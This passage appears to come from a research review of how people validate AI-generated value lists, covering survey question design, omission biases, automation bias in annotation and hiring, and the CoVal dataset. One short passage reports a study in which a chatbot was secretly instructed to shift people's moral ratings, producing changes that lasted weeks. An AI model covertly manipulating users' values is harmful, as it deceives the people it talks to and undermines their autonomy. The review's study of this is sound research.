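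The researchers' list also had gaps. In the first study, students wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on it. More than one student wrote in the school's ranking, an obvious consideration that the researchers had missed despite brainstorming and talking to former MBA students. The researchers added it for the second study. They learned of the omission because students could write their own objectives, which is a good reason to include a validation step in which people write their own lists before seeing the one being tested.

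These results count in favour of machine-written lists. If a model lists trust as a value in the case of the lie to a friend, it may remind a rater of something they care about but would not have written. The results also show that a list people write unaided is incomplete as a standard, so a model's item isn't wrong just because nobody wrote it down. But the students were judging their own objectives, which they knew best. A rater doesn't have that authority when judging whether a duty applies to someone else's situation, so their recognising an item is weaker evidence that it belongs on a value list.

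### What people choose and what they volunteer

Survey researchers face a similar choice between *open* questions, which people answer in their own words, and *closed* questions, which offer a list of answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews experiments that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1979 on what people value in a job. Some respondents answered an open question about what they would most prefer. Others chose from a card with five options: high income, job security, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

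The card made some values look much more popular. Of the people who saw the card, 59.1% chose accomplishment, but only 21.3% of open answers fell into the nearest category, stimulating work. For advancement, the figures were 17.2% and 1.8%. Income and security were about equally popular in both versions, so seeing an option doesn't always make people more likely to choose it.

People may have forgotten about advancement until the card reminded them, or it may have appealed to them only because it was listed. The gap for accomplishment has another possible explanation. In the open version, 17.0% of answers were about satisfaction or liking the job and 15.4% were about pleasant or enjoyable work. The card had neither option, and people who wanted these things may have picked accomplishment as the closest match. Together with stimulating work, these answers come to 53.7%, close to the 59.1%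 for accomplishment. Similarly, a rater who sees a broad item such as "well-being" on a value list may feel that it covers the more specific values they had in mind, and report nothing missing.

Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five options, yet 99% of the people who saw the card chose one of the five. Schuman and Presser then wrote new options based on the open answers, but these still covered only 58% of what people said when they answered freely.

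Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* (2020) gives a similar example from a survey about the issue that mattered most to people's vote in the 2008 US presidential election. Among people who heard five options including the economy, 58% chose it, compared with 35% of those who answered freely. People who heard the options could also name something else, but only 8% did, while 43% of the open answers fell outside the list. Some people may have sincerely decided, after hearing the options, that the economy mattered more than the issue they first thought of. Others probably assumed the interviewer wanted an answer from the list.

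The open answers aren't necessarily more accurate. With the card, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, and in the two follow-up experiments people with more education were less likely to choose security. Neither pattern appeared in the open answers. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that well-designed closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately, which suggests that recognition can bring out real differences in values. But *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that, on balance, open answers do reflect the concerns that matter to people. Bond and colleagues' results fit both findings, since students' own lists favoured their most important objectives but left out others they rated almost as highly.

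Recognising a value is also a poor measure of how much it matters. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 3* (2014), 3,243 Americans ticked the qualities they thought especially important to teach children, then chose up to three as the most important. Among them, 93% ticked being responsible and 55% put it in their top three. For independence, the figures were 77% and 18%. Approval rates alone would make independence look nearly as important as responsibility, even though about three times as many people put responsibility in their top three.

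### Asking people what they have missed

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people overlook objectives and what helps them remember. They first asked 94 students to list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them 36 possible ones and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said in some way that they had thought too narrowly, for example by concentrating on a few things. Another 36% said they had not thought hard enough. These are the students' own explanations, and the question had told them that missing many objectives was common.

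The most useful experiment for judging a "missing" box involved 295 MBA students who were choosing an internship or had just chosen one. They listed 6.4 objectives on average. Bond and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of six prompts for a second attempt. One prompt only asked them to review their list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the ones they miss are just as important. Three of these also set a target, and one provided four categories to consider, such as tangible benefits and professional skills.

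| Prompt | Average number added | People who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning and categories | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning alone produced five times as many additions as the plain request. People could evidently think of many of the missing objectives once they believed there were more to find. This qualifies the 2008 paper's conclusion that low effort did not cause the omissions, because a little encouragement to think harder made a large difference.

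A warning might also lead people to pad their lists, though participants rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9). But most participants had just read that missed objectives are equally important, which may have influenced the ratings. The counts may also include objectives that reworded earlier ones.

The plain request is similar to a box marked "anything missing?". Judging by the earlier studies, nearly all of these students had incomplete lists, yet 80% added nothing when given the plain request. In the equation for reported gaps, the chance that someone with an incomplete list would report a gap was about 20% without the warning and 88% with it. The ValuePrism raters also had a plain request, had no personal stake in the situations, and suggested a missing item 0.35% of the time. Gaps in someone else's list may be easier to spot than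 gaps in one's own, which would make the box somewhat more informative than this comparison suggests.

A demanding prompt has the opposite weakness. People told to add nine items will probably find something to add even to a complete list. Researchers who use such a prompt need to check whether each suggestion belongs before treating it as proof of a gap.

#### Categories and examples

Reading part of a list can make it harder to think of the rest, an effect psychologists call *part-list cueing*. Bond and colleagues tested this with 158 new MBA students, who listed their objectives for choosing a business school. Some wrote on blank lines, some under five headings such as "personal costs", and some began with four sample objectives.

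Students given blank lines wrote 9.2 objectives on average, and those given headings wrote 12.7. Students given four sample objectives had 12.2, including the samples. After Bond and colleagues subtracted the samples that students probably would not have thought of, the average was 10.5, which was not significantly higher than with blank lines. When shown the master list, students given samples recognised 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 in each of the other groups.

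The samples therefore didn't help and may have made the lists less complete. All four were about academic quality or reputation, so they may have drawn attention away from matters such as cost and location. A rater who is asked what is missing just after reading seven model-written items is in a similar position, although no one in this experiment was reviewing a finished list.

Students given headings wrote more, but they missed just as many objectives on the master list as students given blank lines. In a smaller study, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.3 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added an average of 4.5 more when they saw a set of categories. They rated the additions almost as important as their first entries. That study had no comparison group, so the second attempt may have helped as much as the categories did. In the internship experiment, adding categories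 to the warning did not reliably improve on the warning alone.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

People can also overlook large gaps in a list that an expert seems to have prepared. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. It used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with six main branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

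College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw it with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the main branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share of the failures to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

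| People and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | Expected if people had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the starting system, ignition and mischief accounted for 39 of every 100 failures on the full tree. When these branches were missing, students moved only about 6 of those 39 to "other" and divided the rest among the remaining branches. Slovic and colleagues summarise the result as "out of sight, out of mind". Removing the branches also had little effect on how complete people judged the tree to be, a judgement very close to the one a rater makes when asked whether a value list lacks anything.

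The expected figures assume that the answers from the full tree are right. Naming a cause may lead people to overestimate it, and if so, the shortened tree was less misleading than the table suggests. Even so, the two groups were answering the same question about the same cars, so their answers should have been consistent.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate the "other" branch. People may fail to think of the missing causes, file them under a branch that is still there, or trust that the tree includes everything important. They found evidence for the first two reasons but traced none of the effect to trust in the tree. If the same is true of value lists, telling raters to be more sceptical of the model won't help them much with omissions, because the difficulty is thinking of the missing item.

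Expertise helps somewhat. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. That difference is uncertain because only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the shortened one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still did not adjust for them fully. It is less clear who would have comparable expertise in judging a list of moral considerations.

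## Experiments on people reviewing machine suggestions

In the fault-tree experiments, people judged lists that researchers had drawn up. When a machine writes the list, people may also give its suggestions too much weight, which is known as automation bias. Researchers first studied this bias in settings such as aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that it persists when people use AI to help with decisions, including medical diagnoses.

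*Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. When raters review a value list, they make an error of commission if they approve an item that doesn't belong, which makes the list look more correct than it is, and an error of omission if they fail to notice a missing item, which makes it look more complete than it is.

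Both errors occur in medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. In other research, misleading prompts from detection software caused readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

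People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with people at the United States Military Academy. In both samples, people rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Only 3.9% of one sample and 9.0% of the other followed incorrect advice. The researchers could not measure errors of omission, because participants could not correct the information before seeing the advice. An approval study has the same limitation if raters see the list before they have thought about the situation.

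### Choosing labels with and without suggestions

Many judgments about values, unlike mammogram readings, have no correct answer to check them against. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied how suggestions affect people doing a task of this kind. They recruited 410 annotators (350 according to the abstract of the conference version), who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19. They decided which of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions, or "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines.

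A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, each in a different format. One saw a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the labels already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators had also chosen.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
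|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimity was highest, at 38%, when the suggestions were already highlighted.

These percentages resemble approval rates because they measure how much of the model's output people endorsed. A researcher who ran only the assisted versions could report that most annotators confirmed more than 80% of GPT-4's labels. But when annotators worked without suggestions, a majority chose fewer than half of those labels. If the assisted annotators kept every label they would have chosen anyway, the suggestions led them to add 68% to 78% of the labels that an unaided majority would have left out.

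Difficulty recalling labels unaided doesn't explain much of this change, because the control group also had all 20 labels on the form as boxes to tick. A suggestion could still have drawn someone's attention to a label they had overlooked.

#### The effect on the model's score

Researchers often use people's labels as the right answers when they test a model. Schroeder and colleagues calculated how good GPT-4 would look under this procedure, using a score called F1 that combines precision and recall. In the terms used for value lists, it is

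F1 = 2 × correctness × coverage / (correctness + coverage).

A perfect list scores 1, and a list scores poorly if either its correctness or its coverage is low. The example list about lying to protect a friend has 75% correctness and 60% coverage, so its F1 is 0.67.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when its labels were scored against those of unaided annotators. It rose to 0.79 when the same GPT-4 labels were scored against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

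The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. Unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 quotes. Annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19, making it as common as the label for wanting to get back to normal. Someone using the assisted labels to study vaccine decisions would conclude that data mattered far more to these New Yorkers than someone using the unaided labels would.

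#### Why the change would be hard to notice

Annotators who saw suggestions from GPT-4 showed no sign of carelessness. They spent between 66 and 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds in the control group, though part of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Across all groups, annotators failed 11.6% of the comprehension checks, and suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate. Annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better.

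The comprehension checks could not have caught most deference to the model, however, because Schroeder and colleagues built them from quotes that nearly everyone had labeled the same way in an earlier exercise. Someone who read carefully would pass even if they accepted the model's suggestion whenever a quote was ambiguous.

On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 2 (helpful overall), people in the assisted groups gave the suggestions an average rating of 1.24. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to these ratings. This suggests that a simple disclosure on a value-list form would do little to make raters more critical.

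### Catching planted errors

Schroeder and colleagues could not tell how many of the added labels were mistakes, because their task had no agreed answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues used a task with agreed answers. They asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

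Each participant saw ten tables and marked the figure for each as correct or incorrect. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

About half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

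The extra work therefore made people less willing to object but no less accurate. This would still raise the approval rate in an approval study, because the rate depends on how often people object, whether or not they are right. The box for missing items on the ValuePrism form created a similar imbalance, because only raters who reported a missing item had anything to write.

#### Attitudes to AI

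Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more of the wrong figures than those who viewed AI favourably and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views, so an ordinary group of crowdworkers may be fairly trusting of AI.

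This pattern is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their checking. It does mean two teams could get different approval rates for the same value list because their raters feel differently about AI. If raters know or guess that a model wrote the list, researchers would need to measure these attitudes to know how much they affect approval.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The first three figures didn't affect later performance either, so people who had just seen three errors were no better at catching the next ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already trying hard and that some of the tables were too difficult for them.

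#### Easy and difficult errors

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a figure with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The study used just ten tables, so each percentage is based on very few examples, but the difference between 31% and the other two rates is large.

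In the equation for approval rates, f is the chance that a rater approves an item that doesn't belong. Here f was 0.18 for spelling errors and 0.69 for errors about the rules. The difference matters a great deal if researchers use planted errors to correct an approval rate. Suppose that raters approve 90% of the items on some value lists and would approve 97% of the items that belong. If f is 0.18, the correction formula gives

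q = (0.90 − 0.18) / (0.97 − 0.18) = 91%.

If f is 0.69, it gives

q = (0.90 − 0.69) / (0.97 − 0.69) = 75%.

Errors in value lists are probably more like the errors about the rules than the spelling errors, because a model is more likely to list a plausible but irrelevant value than obvious nonsense.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results show which errors reviewers missed but not how many the reviewers would have avoided by finding the figures themselves.

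### Topic lists and hiring decisions

Writing a list of topics resembles writing a value list more than checking a single figure does. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to identify the topics in a set of documents, with and without a list from a language model. The experts settled on 12 topics with the model's list and 27 without it. The model's list had missed five topics.

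The experts lost detail when they started from the model's list, even though they could add to it. A shorter list isn't necessarily less complete, since one broad topic can cover several narrow ones. But if raters of a value list behave the same way, they will tend to accept the model's level of detail and may not notice that "well-being" has replaced several more specific concerns.

Choi and colleagues also had the experts assign topics to passages. When the experts saw the model's suggestions, their agreement with it rose from 44% to 72%, and they worked faster. The rise in agreement resembles the one among Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers, which suggests that expertise doesn't remove the anchoring effect. But with only four experts, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

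#### Recommendations that favoured opposite groups

A hiring experiment at the University of Washington gives stronger evidence of deference, because the researchers varied the direction of the advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any scenario in which a participant chose him. This and another exclusion left 1,526 scenarios.

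Without recommendations, participants favoured White and non-White candidates about equally often. Wilson and colleagues then showed them simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. When the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, participants had a 90% chance of favouring White candidates, compared with 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates for those jobs. When the bias was milder, participants' choices closely matched the recommendations.

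Better judgment cannot explain this, because the candidates were equally qualified and people followed the AI whichever group it favoured. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor in quality, the chance of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs fell by 44.6 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Raters' opinion of a model is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it has influenced them.

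Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". But participants resisted even severe bias only slightly.

The experiment may exaggerate how much people defer when they have a good reason to disagree. When candidates are equally qualified, following a recommendation is an easy way to choose. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so participants had no similar reason to pick that one. Judgments about value lists may often resemble a choice between equally qualified candidates, since many values are somewhat relevant to a situation and raters have no obvious point at which to stop approving them.

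### Moral judgments and AI advice

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether AI can influence moral judgments. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same unusual answer to most of the dilemmas. Each participant heard four of the actors before answering. The other two groups heard recordings that they believed came from an AI. One group heard only the AI's answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of ethical reasoning for each answer.

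The AI that gave reasons influenced people significantly more than the AI that didn't, and about as much as the human majority did. With around 41 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority. The researchers' measure of conformity is also hard to interpret. They say they compared people's answers with predictions based on the control group, but they treat closeness to those predictions as conformity, when it would normally suggest independence.

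Participants gave each answer aloud and also wrote it on a private form. Among those who heard a majority of human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% when an AI gave its answers with reasons and 0.8% when it gave no reasons. People often went along with the actors aloud but disagreed on the form. Those who heard the AI had little reason to hide their opinions from it, so their written answers are more likely to reflect what they thought. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds.

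If reasons have this effect, the explanations in ValuePrism may have raised approval as well as helping raters understand the items. Similarly, in a study by Umerenkov and colleagues described in *AI Consilium* (2026), explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. But according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A rater can easily check whether an explanation makes sense, but cannot as easily check whether the value matters enough to list.

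#### Changes in people's own values

A conversation with a model can also affect how people describe their own values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed text of considerations generated by the same models.

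All participants then completed a questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests such as achievement, and less to values concerning other people, than those who had read the fixed text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to medium effect. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

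The experiment shows that the timing of a question can matter, but it doesn't show how reading a list affects people's values, because the control group had also read AI-generated considerations. Answers in the ValuePrism agreement study may partly reflect the explanations people had just read, and some might have changed if the researchers had asked again later.

Models that try to persuade people can have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how wrong various acts were and then discussed them with a chatbot for about five minutes. The chatbot had secret instructions to raise low ratings and reduce high ones. The changes lasted at least two weeks. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which could produce the same pattern, but Rahman and colleagues report that neutral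 conversations in the experiment had no such effect.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterarguments. The study had no comparison group that read arguments written by people, so the arguments may have mattered more than their source.

These changes in opinion don't always affect what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers. Neither kind of advice changed how much participants gave. Raters give up nothing when they approve an item on a form, so approval is more like stating an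 opinion than giving away money.

#### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the reasons

Someone can also accept a model's conclusion without sharing its values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the decision that the person's values seemed to favour but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. The third matched the person's values in both its decision and its reasons.

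When participants chose which adviser to ask, they most often (40% of the time) picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision. Park and colleagues had inferred each person's preferred decision from a general questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the advice that was meant to oppose their view. Even so, the result shows that people can like an adviser's reasons and its conclusions to different degrees.

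To create the advice, the researchers had a model argue for both decisions from each of two competing values. For example, when a parent is choosing between a promotion and time with the children, concern for the family can support either taking the promotion to earn more money or staying at home. Separate annotators, who didn't know the intended answers, could usually identify both the decision and the value behind it. The same value can therefore support convincing arguments for opposite decisions, which is another reason to doubt that approval of a valence label shows the label is correct.

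### Improvement or deference

People may follow a suggestion because it is better than their own answer. This clearly happens on questions where the correct answer is known. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw that opinion before or after forming their own.

The same may be true of subjective labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) asked people to label texts before showing them a model's answers. Those answers sometimes included things the annotators had missed, such as that someone who said "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was probably a vegetarian. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), models found moral content in some social media posts where no human annotator had found any, and an independent expert agreed with the models in most of the cases reviewed. However,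 if the expert knew the models' answers, this review could be subject to the same anchoring as any other.

Unaided annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment may have overlooked labels too. GPT-4's labels were 40% correct when judged against the unaided annotators' majority votes, and 81% to 87% correct when judged against the assisted annotators' labels. These percentages don't show which group was closer to the truth, and the true accuracy could lie between the two estimates.

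*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that annotators labelling hateful posts agreed with one another about as much with hints from a model (kappa 0.59) as without them (0.57). The hints could still have moved their labels towards the model's answers without changing how often they agreed with one another.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that agreement fell only slightly when two annotators labelled emotions in text without seeing a model's answers, but they took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the answers. The comparison began with only 40 passages, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The time difference explains why researchers keep using assisted review, even though Schroeder and colleagues found no time saving.

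#### Designs that could tell them apart

Researchers can separate improvement from deference by showing people some suggestions that the model did not make for that text or situation. For each kind of suggestion, they would measure

effect = share who choose the item when it is suggested − share who choose it when it is not.

In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's real suggestions shifted majority choices by 41 to 47 points. Researchers could test whether people follow almost any suggestion by also suggesting labels borrowed from other quotes. These labels would have to be believable for the test to work. If majority approval of them rose from 5% to 10%, people would be following the model mainly when its suggestions fitted the quote. If approval rose from 5% to 50%, people would be following almost any suggestion.

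Reversing a suggestion, as Wilson and colleagues did, is another good test. For a value list, researchers could tell one group of reviewers that loyalty supports an action and another group that loyalty opposes it, with an equally good explanation for each. If the groups judged independently of the suggestions, they would tend to favour the same label. If each group approved the label it saw, approval would be little evidence of whether loyalty supports or opposes the action, though the result could also mean that loyalty counts in both directions.

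Researchers could also give two groups suggestions from different models, such as GPT-4 and Llama. These models often disagreed about Schroeder and colleagues' quotes, with an F1 of 0.62 when one model's labels were scored against the other's. If suggestions improved people's judgment, the two groups should reach similar answers where the models differed. If people were deferring to the suggestions, each group's answers would move towards the labels it saw. This test would miss mistakes that both models made.

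New judges could also compare the aided and unaided answers without knowing which is which. If they preferred the aided answers, that would be evidence of improvement, as long as length or polish didn't reveal which answers were aided. Checking whether people keep their new opinions is much less useful. The covertly persuasive chatbot changed ratings for at least two weeks, so a lasting change could come from a misleading suggestion as easily as from a good one.

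### How value lists differ from suggested labels

These experiments show how suggestions influence reviewers, but their numbers can't be applied directly to value lists. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators decided whether a speaker had mentioned something, such as family or an employer. ValuePrism's raters used a more lenient standard, so someone who would never have listed respect could still sincerely approve it. A high approval rate for value lists can therefore occur without much anchoring, and it would be a mistake to reduce the 97% figure by the amount that suggestions raised agreement with GPT-4's labels.

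Errors of omission are probably more serious for value lists. An annotator with a fixed set of 20 labels can compare the suggested ones with the rest and add any that are missing, but a rater looking at a finished value list has no full set to compare it with. Choi and colleagues' experiment is more relevant because the experts had to think of topics for themselves, and they produced fewer than half as many when they started from the model's list.

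The inflated F1 scores also suggest a risk in using approved lists to judge other models. If people approve every item on a model-written rubric without adding what it lacks, a model that makes the same omissions will lose no marks for them. This may favor models other than the one that wrote the rubric. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with unaided people, so a standard based on one model's answers would have made the other look better too.

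## Value datasets that asked people for more than approval

OpenAI's CoVal dataset, from January 2026, let people disagree with a ready-made list of criteria by rating a criterion negatively or writing their own. The researchers later tested whether the criteria predicted which answers people preferred. Other projects have asked people to confirm a statement of their own values, or to think of values themselves before checking the ones a model generated.

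### Criteria that people could reject or add

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in the original survey for CoVal. They all read English, and about a third lived in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report that each participant saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four model-written answers and then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10. They could also write and rate their own criteria.

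A positive rating meant that an answer should do what the criterion described, and a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so. The size of the number showed how much the participant cared. A participant could therefore give 0 to a criterion that didn't matter and −8 to one that mattered because a good answer would do the opposite, whereas a yes-or-no form would record both as rejections.

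Signed ratings can also expose yes-saying when two criteria conflict, much as opposite statements do in a survey. For the basic income prompt, the average rating was positive for a criterion that called for arguments on both sides and negative for one that called for a clear, one-sided stance. This is only suggestive, because the published example doesn't show which criteria were ready-made, and a participant could write a criterion in order to rate it negatively. Hitzig and colleagues don't report how often people rejected criteria they hadn't written, but this could be calculated from the individual ratings in the released data.

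The participants also had more time and training than the ValuePrism raters. They took a quiz on writing criteria, which taught them to include what an answer should avoid as well as what it should do. They spent a median of about 22 minutes on each prompt, including the rankings and written explanations.

Even so, some people used the box for new criteria to express approval, writing "Yes", "+1" or "I like this". Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove these entries. They also removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory, too subjective or irrelevant to the prompt. This left 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria, or 15.4 per prompt.

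Hitzig and colleagues don't say how many of the 15,000 criteria participants wrote, but we can estimate it roughly. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made criteria, participants wrote the other 9.4 per prompt, on average. An average of 16.7 people worked on each prompt, so they added about one usable criterion for every two chances they had. If different people saw different ready-made criteria, the true rate is lower.

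This estimate isn't directly comparable to the rate at which people reported gaps in ValuePrism, because CoVal participants had practised writing criteria and a new criterion didn't have to fill a gap. Three of the new criteria for the basic income prompt call for examples or evidence from places that have tried such a policy. Others concern style, such as using simple analogies, and wouldn't count as values on most lists.

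Participants wrote their additions after reading the ready-made criteria, which Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge "may anchor responses". Participants rated their own additions but not one another's, so these ratings show what individual participants wanted but not whether others agreed.

### Predicting which answers people prefer

To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues used them to score new answers and checked whether people preferred the answers with higher scores. The score for the full set of criteria is

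score = Σ (mean rating × n^¼) / highest achievable score,

where the sum covers the criteria that an answer meets and n is the number of people who rated each one. With the same mean rating, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as a criterion that only its author rated. Participants' own additions therefore tend to count for less than the ready-made criteria.

They also tested a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps for each prompt up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict or overlap. An answer's score is the share of those criteria it meets.

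The test used 140 prompts and 982 participants, of whom 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 had never seen the prompts or criteria. They ranked three answers to each prompt: the favourite from the original survey, a model's rewrite of it to meet more of the criteria, and the same model's rewrite of it to be generally clearer and more helpful.

People preferred the higher-scored answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was similar for new and returning participants. Hitzig and colleagues also averaged everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking for each prompt. The scores matched the crowd's order for pairs of answers 75% of the time with the full criteria and 76% with CoVal-core.

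Scores can agree more with the crowd than with individuals because averaging hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another, and the scores favour the same answer. The scores then match the crowd's choice but only 60% of individual choices.

This is stronger evidence than approval because the criteria could have failed the test. If participants had approved irrelevant criteria out of politeness or haste, those criteria would have been little help in predicting what other people preferred. The new participants also had no earlier ratings to stay consistent with.

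The size of the effect is harder to interpret. On the four answers from the original survey, agreement with the crowd was only 61% for the full criteria and 58% for CoVal-core, although the people ranking those answers had also rated the criteria. The original answers also had a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to rank, since larger score differences predicted preferences better. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of answers are too different for a simple comparison. The later test may have produced a better result because adding material to meet the criteria also made answers longer or more detailed. The general rewrite helps control for this only if the two rewrites were similar in length.

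#### Good predictions from an incomplete list

Criteria can predict preferences well and still leave out much of what matters. Suppose that people judge answers on two equally important considerations, honesty and kindness, and that differences between answers in honesty are unrelated to differences in kindness. If both kinds of difference follow a normal distribution, a list that contains only honesty will pick the preferred answer with probability

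1/2 + arcsin(1/√2) / π = 0.75.

A list that omits half of what people care about could therefore agree with them as often as CoVal's scores agreed with the crowd. Random variation in the rankings would also reduce agreement, so this doesn't show that CoVal omits half of the relevant values.

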